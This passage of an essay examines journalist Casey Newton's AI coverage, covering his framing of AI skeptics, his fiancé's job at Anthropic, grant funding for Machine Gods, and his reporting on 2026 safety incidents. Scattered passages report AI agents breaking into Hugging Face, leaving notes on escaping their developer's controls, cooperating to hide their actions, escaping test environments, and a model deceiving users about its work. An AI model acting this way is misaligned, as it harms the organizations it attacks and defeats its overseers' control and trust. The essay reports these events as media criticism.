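- teachers who fear that students will use AI to avoid thinking;
- writers and artists who worry about its effect on human culture;
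- scholars around Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, who see AI as a source of power for large companies;
- a "Princeton school", led by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who like AI but reject predictions of doom.

Riley thought only the "neo-Luddite wing," which includes Zitron, came close to Newton's description. When he pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI. Willison (2024), a programmer Riley listed among the technical skeptics, said the label sounded right.

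The view Newton criticized did exist, though more as a mood than a school of thought. In early 2025, Read observed that Newton, Nate Silver and Ezra Klein were all responding to a dismissive attitude on social media and paying little attention to rigorous critics. Read was sometimes annoyed by that attitude too, and he agreed that AI's output had become much more reliable since 2022. Karpf admitted that he had probably posted some version of "AI is fake and it sucks" himself, as a joke about a headline.

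The two-camp scheme sorts critics by how capable they think AI is, but many of them object to something else, so better models cannot make the scheme accurate. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the view of a cognitive scientist who thought such reasoning was out of reach. But a teacher whose students let a chatbot write their essays has a different objection, and a better chatbot makes that problem worse. DAIR's scholars likewise have more reason to worry about who controls AI as it becomes more powerful.

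Newton replied to his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, a column for paying subscribers. According to Karpf, Newton still thought the framing was fair. Marcus wrote that Newton had accused skeptics of intellectual dishonesty and of having little interest in whether scaling would lead to superintelligence. Marcus called the second charge false because he had been writing about that question since his newsletter's first post. He also thought Newton had avoided responding to the complaint about misrepresenting the field.

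### Crypto, the metaverse and whom to believe

Other critics thought the essay reflected Newton's habit of repeating what the industry says. Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, recalled that in 2021 Newton had wondered whether crypto's skeptics were just people who had reached an age when they no longer wanted to understand new technology. In January 2024, Newton said on Hard Fork that he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about crypto. Marx also found the essay's examples of AI's usefulness overwhelmingly positive, and wrote that many of the stories it linked to did not support what Newton said about them.

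Newton has since added evidence for the crypto charge in his farewell to Hard Fork, where he wrote that he was still haunted by the thought that Sam Bankman-Fried would have come on the show and "beguiled us" if it had started slightly earlier.

Zitron accused Newton and Roose of promoting one hype cycle after another in *The Phony Comforts of AI Optimism*. Marcus quoted Zitron's earlier complaint that Newton had repeated Mark Zuckerberg's claims about the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, to keep his access. Newton had published *What the metaverse pessimists are missing* in Platformer, with a subtitle that described Meta's vision as "already well on its way". The column shows that he had misjudged a skeptical consensus before, but it doesn't establish his motive.

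These precedents are a reason to check Newton's claims about AI, but only weak evidence against them. Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, so ignoring the executives would have led to worse predictions. Karpf instead wanted journalists to judge a mistaken forecast more harshly when more money and power stood behind it, because an executive's prediction is also a way to raise funds or block a rival. That advice still makes sense when the executives turn out to be roughly right.

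Marx's more important argument was that lawmakers who accept that superintelligence is coming may write rules that suit the companies building it. Marx thought Sam Altman had promoted the idea to get such rules. Newton later conceded part of this. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) called AI companies flawed messengers whom people could reasonably accuse of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture their regulators. He understood why the public had dismissed the companies' warnings, but he still thought people should take them seriously.

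### "AI denialism"

Newton wrote about the skeptics again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He had posted on Bluesky about a report that one agent left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's controls, and the hostile replies surprised him. He answered three of the skeptics' arguments in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026).

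Some users called the attack a marketing stunt. Newton thought this was ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days. He considered a stronger version of this claim, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted the benefit could outweigh the damage. Others wrote that software has no intentions and only follows its prompt. Newton replied that a lab can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. Still others said the agents were imitating hacker stories in their training data. Newton agreed that training data probably influenced them, but thought people should worry more if science fiction can come true because models are trained on it.

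Newton's answers are sound, but his opponents were mostly pseudonymous Bluesky users. A better-informed objection came a month later, when Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed Anil Seth's criticism of a viral post that described the agents as "secret AI civilizations". Seth, who studies consciousness, agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that labs must improve their testing and containment, but he objected to the post's language. The word "denialism" does not fit someone who accepts the danger and disputes how to describe it. Newton's column also gave the wrong motive for the attack, which Newton (2026) corrected on 31 August in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

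By September, parts of the left had come to share Newton's impatience. Silver had complained in January 2025 that the left was "totally out to lunch" on AI. Futrelle (2026) called for fear and aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*.

### AI realism

When they launched Machine Gods in October 2026, Newton and Roose described the AI debate differently, as a spectrum. At one end they put skeptics, naming Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, who start from the belief that flaws in language models will keep them from anything like superintelligence. At the other end they put accelerationists, who want the government to help the technology spread as fast as possible. Newton and Roose placed themselves in between, with the hundreds of millions of people who want to know what the week's AI news means for them.

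In 2024, Newton sorted only AI's critics into camps, and he sided with the safety researchers. He left out accelerationists, and noted that he had heard nobody at the Curve argue for going faster. In 2026, accelerationists were one of the two camps, and safety researchers no longer had their own. The tone also changed. Newton had concluded in 2024 that AI would transform human life, potentially radically, but in 2026 he and Roose promised "considered uncertainty" and wrote that nothing was inevitable. They acknowledged that AI had not yet delivered the miracles its makers had promised, and they wanted journalists to ask what could go right as well as what was bad.

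The word "between" makes Newton and Roose's position sound more neutral than it is. They wrote that the people warning of catastrophe had been right about many things for a long time. On a spectrum with those people at one end, the two hosts would be much closer to them than to the middle. Their position may well be right, given what happened in 2026, but they can't defend it on the grounds that it is in the middle.

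Newton and Roose also wrote that both poles of the debate reflect self-interest. An academic who has spent a career on other approaches to AI may worry that the industry took the wrong path, and an "oligarch" with AI investments may find any regulation intolerable. The investor's motive is easier to establish, because regulation could cost him money. Marcus has a professional stake in the alternatives he has promoted for decades, but that doesn't make his argument wrong, and he published his doubts about neural networks long before the current boom. Readers can fairly apply the same test to Newton, who has a personal tie to Anthropic.

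Critics had already objected to a similar argument from Roose. In 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that no one could be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* accepted this as literally true but hardly worth saying, and argued that Roose meant it to cover many other claims.

Including Bender repeats a mistake from 2024. Riley had placed her with the DAIR scholars, whose main concern is corporate power. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (November 2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast she co-hosts, attacked leading Democrats for moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups after voters had rejected data centers. Her complaint was about who gains political influence from AI, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not address that.

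## Disclosure, access and the treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic

Newton's partner has been a software engineer at Anthropic since January 2025. Newton discloses this in Platformer's *Ethics policy*, which he revised on 21 February 2026 to add that the two were engaged. He writes that his partner found and applied for the job independently, and that Anthropic did not know about the relationship during the application process.

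Under the policy, Newton's fiancé will not give him confidential information about Anthropic or act as a source. The fiancé works outside product and policy, Newton's main interests. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. Newton emails the disclosure to every new subscriber and links to it in every edition. He also promises a notice at the top of any column that is mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if it does not mention Anthropic.

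That last promise is rightly broad, because a damaging story about OpenAI could help Anthropic as much as a flattering one about Anthropic would. Newton's columns of 31 August and 10, 17 and 29 September 2026 all open with the notice. The 22 October column does not. In it, Newton and Roose introduced Machine Gods, but they also discussed the AI debate and promoted an interview with researchers whom OpenAI had fired. They may have thought of the column as an announcement, but Newton put the notice on his farewell to Hard Fork, which was also about a podcast.

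### Rules about money

Newton holds no individual stocks. He has retirement accounts whose contents he does not control, and stock options in his former employer, Vox Media, which he discloses when he writes about Vox or The Verge as institutions. Nobody at Platformer may accept payment for writing about a company, or do paid consulting or speaking at the companies it covers. The staff pay their own way to company events and refuse gifts worth more than a branded mug or T-shirt. They may accept free trials of software and, rarely, hardware, but they buy whatever they use regularly.

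Companies that Platformer covers cannot advertise in it, and advertisers have no control over what it publishes. The ban on ads from these companies rules out the most direct way for an AI lab to fund the newsletter. It also costs Platformer revenue, because technology companies would be natural buyers of ads in a technology newsletter.

The February revision came nine months before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Newton's statement about individual stocks covers only himself, and that version of the policy does not address whether his household has any stake in Anthropic's share price. Newton invites suggestions for improving the disclosure, and a sentence on this would be useful, especially now that the company is public.

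### Disclosure or recusal

A journalist with a conflict of interest can disclose it or stop covering the subject. Newton's disclosure is unusually detailed and lets readers judge the work for themselves, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The notice is also the same on every column, so readers can't use it to decide which of Newton's judgments to doubt. Nobody outside the household can check whether the couple keep their promise about confidential information, though the same is true of most such promises.

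Recusal would remove more of the problem. But if the conflict extends to Anthropic's competitors and the industry at large, as Newton's own policy implies, he would have to stop writing about AI altogether, and AI is the first subject on Platformer's list. He could assign stories about Anthropic to someone else, but he would still be that person's editor and the publication's founder.

The ethics handbooks of *The New York Times* and NPR have long told journalists to raise family conflicts with a supervisor, who can take them off a story. Newton has no supervisor at Platformer, so he has to make this decision himself. The *Times* presumably thought disclosure was enough in his case, since he kept co-hosting Hard Fork for 20 months after his partner joined Anthropic.

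NPR's position is less clear, because it distributes Machine Gods but does not own it. Newton and Roose each own half of the company that makes the show (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*). NPR's public editor examined the arrangement in a November column titled *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (McBride, 2026).

### What access brings and costs

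Access reporting depends on regular contact with the executives and staff of the companies it covers. Its advantage is that these people know things outsiders don't, as Newton's sources on the OpenAI board crisis did. The disadvantage is that they can also withhold information, so a reporter has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The pressure to provide friendly coverage in return for access depends on the source. An executive choosing which podcast to appear on might well reward such coverage, whereas the employees who told Platformer about problems at Microsoft and Amazon in 2023 were not rewarding friendly coverage of their employers. Machine Gods devotes one of its two weekly episodes to interviews, and NPR advertised the show as giving audiences "access to the leaders actively shaping the future of technology".

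In *OpenAI connects the Dots*, a column of 29 September, Newton (2026) reviewed Dots, OpenAI's new agent for office work, a couple of hours after getting access to it. He had also attended a question-and-answer session at which Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product someday. Dots impressed Newton more than other recent agents, including Meta's. It had found his new office's lease, searched city websites and answered all but two of an insurance broker's questions about the building.

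The column was useful to readers deciding whether to pay for Dots, and good publicity for OpenAI on launch day. Newton said his testing was limited and that giving an agent access to email and bank accounts could go badly. He also reported that OpenAI had just scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Trustworthiness was the main doubt about OpenAI's products at the time, and a couple of hours of testing is too short to assess it. But the column praised Anthropic's rival, so it is poor evidence that Newton's personal tie determines what he likes.

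In his farewell to Hard Fork, Newton wrote that he and Roose were "steeped in Silicon Valley founder culture" and that it was contagious. Critics who accuse him of repeating the industry's claims have suggested that he does it to keep his access. His own account suggests that he may instead have come to see things as the people around him do. That would be harder to correct, because he might not notice it happening.

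### Who funded Machine Gods

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also supports Platformer's fellow, gave Machine Gods $480,000 and NPR's Power and Influence team $250,000. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reported that these were the first awards from a new fund and that grantees would make all editorial decisions. The grant to Machine Gods alone exceeded the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell had committed over the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

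Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Tarbell's funding supports that description. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent of that money.

Coefficient Giving's main funders have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors. *The New York Times* expected his stake to be worth billions when the company went public, and reported that he worried Anthropic and AI were advancing too quickly for society to control (excerpted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

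This gives Newton's work a second, though distant, link to Anthropic. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that firewalls separate the center from both its donors and the newsrooms it funds. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when Newton worked with it through Platformer. A donor who is publicly uneasy about Anthropic's pace is also unlikely to demand favorable coverage of it.

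The grant is more likely to influence which subjects the show covers. Tarbell's priorities include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, their lobbying and their safety incidents, as well as AI's potential benefits. Newton already took AI's dangers seriously in 2024, so that view did not come from the grant. But if the show came to depend on funders who share it, changing his mind could put their funding at risk. Money for journalism also comes from outside the safety movement. OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project and AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute.

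NPR sells the ads for Machine Gods, so Platformer's ban on ads from companies it covers does not automatically apply to the show. NPR did not say in its announcement of the show whether AI labs could sponsor it.

### The attack, the warnings and the resignation

Newton wrote about serious safety problems at OpenAI and Anthropic in the late summer of 2026. On 31 August he returned to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which he had already covered at least twice. He based the column on a 91-page report by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and on a post by Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers. He described how the agents had cooperated and tried to hide their actions, and quoted Cotra's view that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin inside the company.

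Newton was fairly restrained in blaming OpenAI. He called its planned changes to its testing and monitoring "the least that the company can do", but noted that no law had required it to publish so much or to let outside researchers investigate. He considered the light regulation of AI companies in the United States a larger problem. He asked whether the findings should prompt lawmakers to work faster on ways to control the pace of development, and the subtitle suggested listening to the industry's own calls for a slowdown.

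On 7 September, Newton urged readers to take new warnings from OpenAI seriously despite the company's obvious interests. One came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote about self-improving AI systems and how poorly the world had prepared for them.

Moments before Newton sent out that column, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His post received 159 million views. Newton admitted on 10 September that it had made little impression on him at first, which he said revealed something about "the bubble I inhabit". Anthropic employees had quit over safety before, and Pachocki had just raised similar concerns in milder language. Newton's familiarity with the subject helped him put the resignation in context but made him slow to see why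 it shocked other people.

The column quotes Coxon's accusation near the top and doesn't try to discredit him. It then gives a fairly sympathetic history of Anthropic, describing its founders as people who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Newton also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but he believed the company was "trying its best".

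Newton wrote that Anthropic had its own security incidents, in which its models broke out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations. He linked to the company's account of the incidents and added in parentheses that Anthropic had hired METR to investigate.

Newton devoted one of these columns to OpenAI's incident, with independent evidence and detailed descriptions of the agents' behavior. He covered Anthropic's incident in two sentences of a column about something else. A skeptical reader would expect this difference from a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic.

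A reporter with no connection to either company might well have divided the space in the same way. Newton had a long independent report to discuss in OpenAI's case, and OpenAI's attack was already the subject of a Senate inquiry. Anthropic had announced METR's investigation only the day before his column. A better test would be how much attention Newton gave METR's findings about Anthropic once they were available.

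The remedies he covered were less one-sided. In the Coxon column, he discussed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, restricting Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He doubted that it would become law but endorsed Sanders's complaint that technology companies were losing control of what they built. He then reported on an inquiry opened by Senator Josh Hawley, who focused on OpenAI's attack but also asked about other incidents.

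### A less charitable view of Anthropic

The technology journalist Brian Merchant thinks Anthropic has cultivated and profited from its reputation for caution. In *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, an episode of WNYC's radio program On the Media, he discussed how the company had positioned itself as the "ethical AI company" and won a place at the launch of the Pope's encyclical on AI. That image seemed to be contributing to a valuation of nearly $1 trillion and plans to go public.

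Newton also mentioned the valuation and the coming share sale, but he used them to explain why the public now noticed warnings that Hubinger had been making for years. A reporter taking Merchant's approach would ask whether those warnings helped sell the company.

That question suits Hubinger's post better than Coxon's. Hubinger is a senior employee who admits the danger and vouches for his employer's good intentions, which supports the image Merchant describes, whether or not he means to. Coxon had left, and he accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives about ten weeks before the company went public, which is hard to see as marketing. Newton was right to treat the resignation as a serious warning, but his column would have been stronger if he had said explicitly that his doubts about companies as messengers applied to Anthropic.

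### Two segments on NPR

The contrast was sharper in two segments that Newton and Roose made for NPR's *All Things Considered*. Roose and Newton (2026) interviewed Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak on 23 October in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*. The two said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Two weeks earlier, NPR's news report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) had included OpenAI's reply that it fired them and a third employee, Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. The short web summary of the interview leaves out OpenAI's reply. In Platformer, Newton and Roose had at least described the interview as the researchers' "side of the story".

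In *Machine Gods*, Roose and Newton (2026) looked back at Anthropic's early days on 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading. NPR's 48-word summary describes fewer than 200 people in a cramped office who "obsessed over AI safety and viewed business as an afterthought". It does not mention Newton's fiancé, but it is too short to show what the hosts told listeners, and Platformer promises a notice on columns, not on radio segments. Still, NPR could easily have put a notice on the page, and many people will see the summary without hearing the audio.

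The segments presented OpenAI through the accusations of people it had fired and Anthropic through its idealistic beginnings. News events prompted both segments, and Anthropic was a natural subject for Roose, who had profiled the company in 2023. Because Roose shares responsibility for these choices, they are weaker evidence about Newton.

### Why the columns cannot settle the question

A handful of columns and segments cannot prove that Newton favors Anthropic, because the two companies did not do the same things at the same time. OpenAI's incident was better documented, and its former employees were willing to be interviewed. But the coverage cannot rule out favoritism either, because bias can affect which tips a reporter pursues and which calls he makes, and readers cannot see those decisions in published work. Newton could also be harder on Anthropic to prove his independence.

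The conflict could reduce coverage of Anthropic even if Newton were entirely fair. An Anthropic employee with a complaint might hesitate to take it to a reporter who lives with one of their colleagues, however careful the couple are. Platformer would then have fewer stories from inside Anthropic than from inside OpenAI, and readers couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of sources or a lack of interest.

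A stronger test would compare Newton's coverage of Anthropic before and after January 2025 with other reporters' coverage of the same events. It would have to consider the stories he broke as well as the tone of his columns, and account for Anthropic's growth over the same years from a small lab into one of the most valuable companies in the world.
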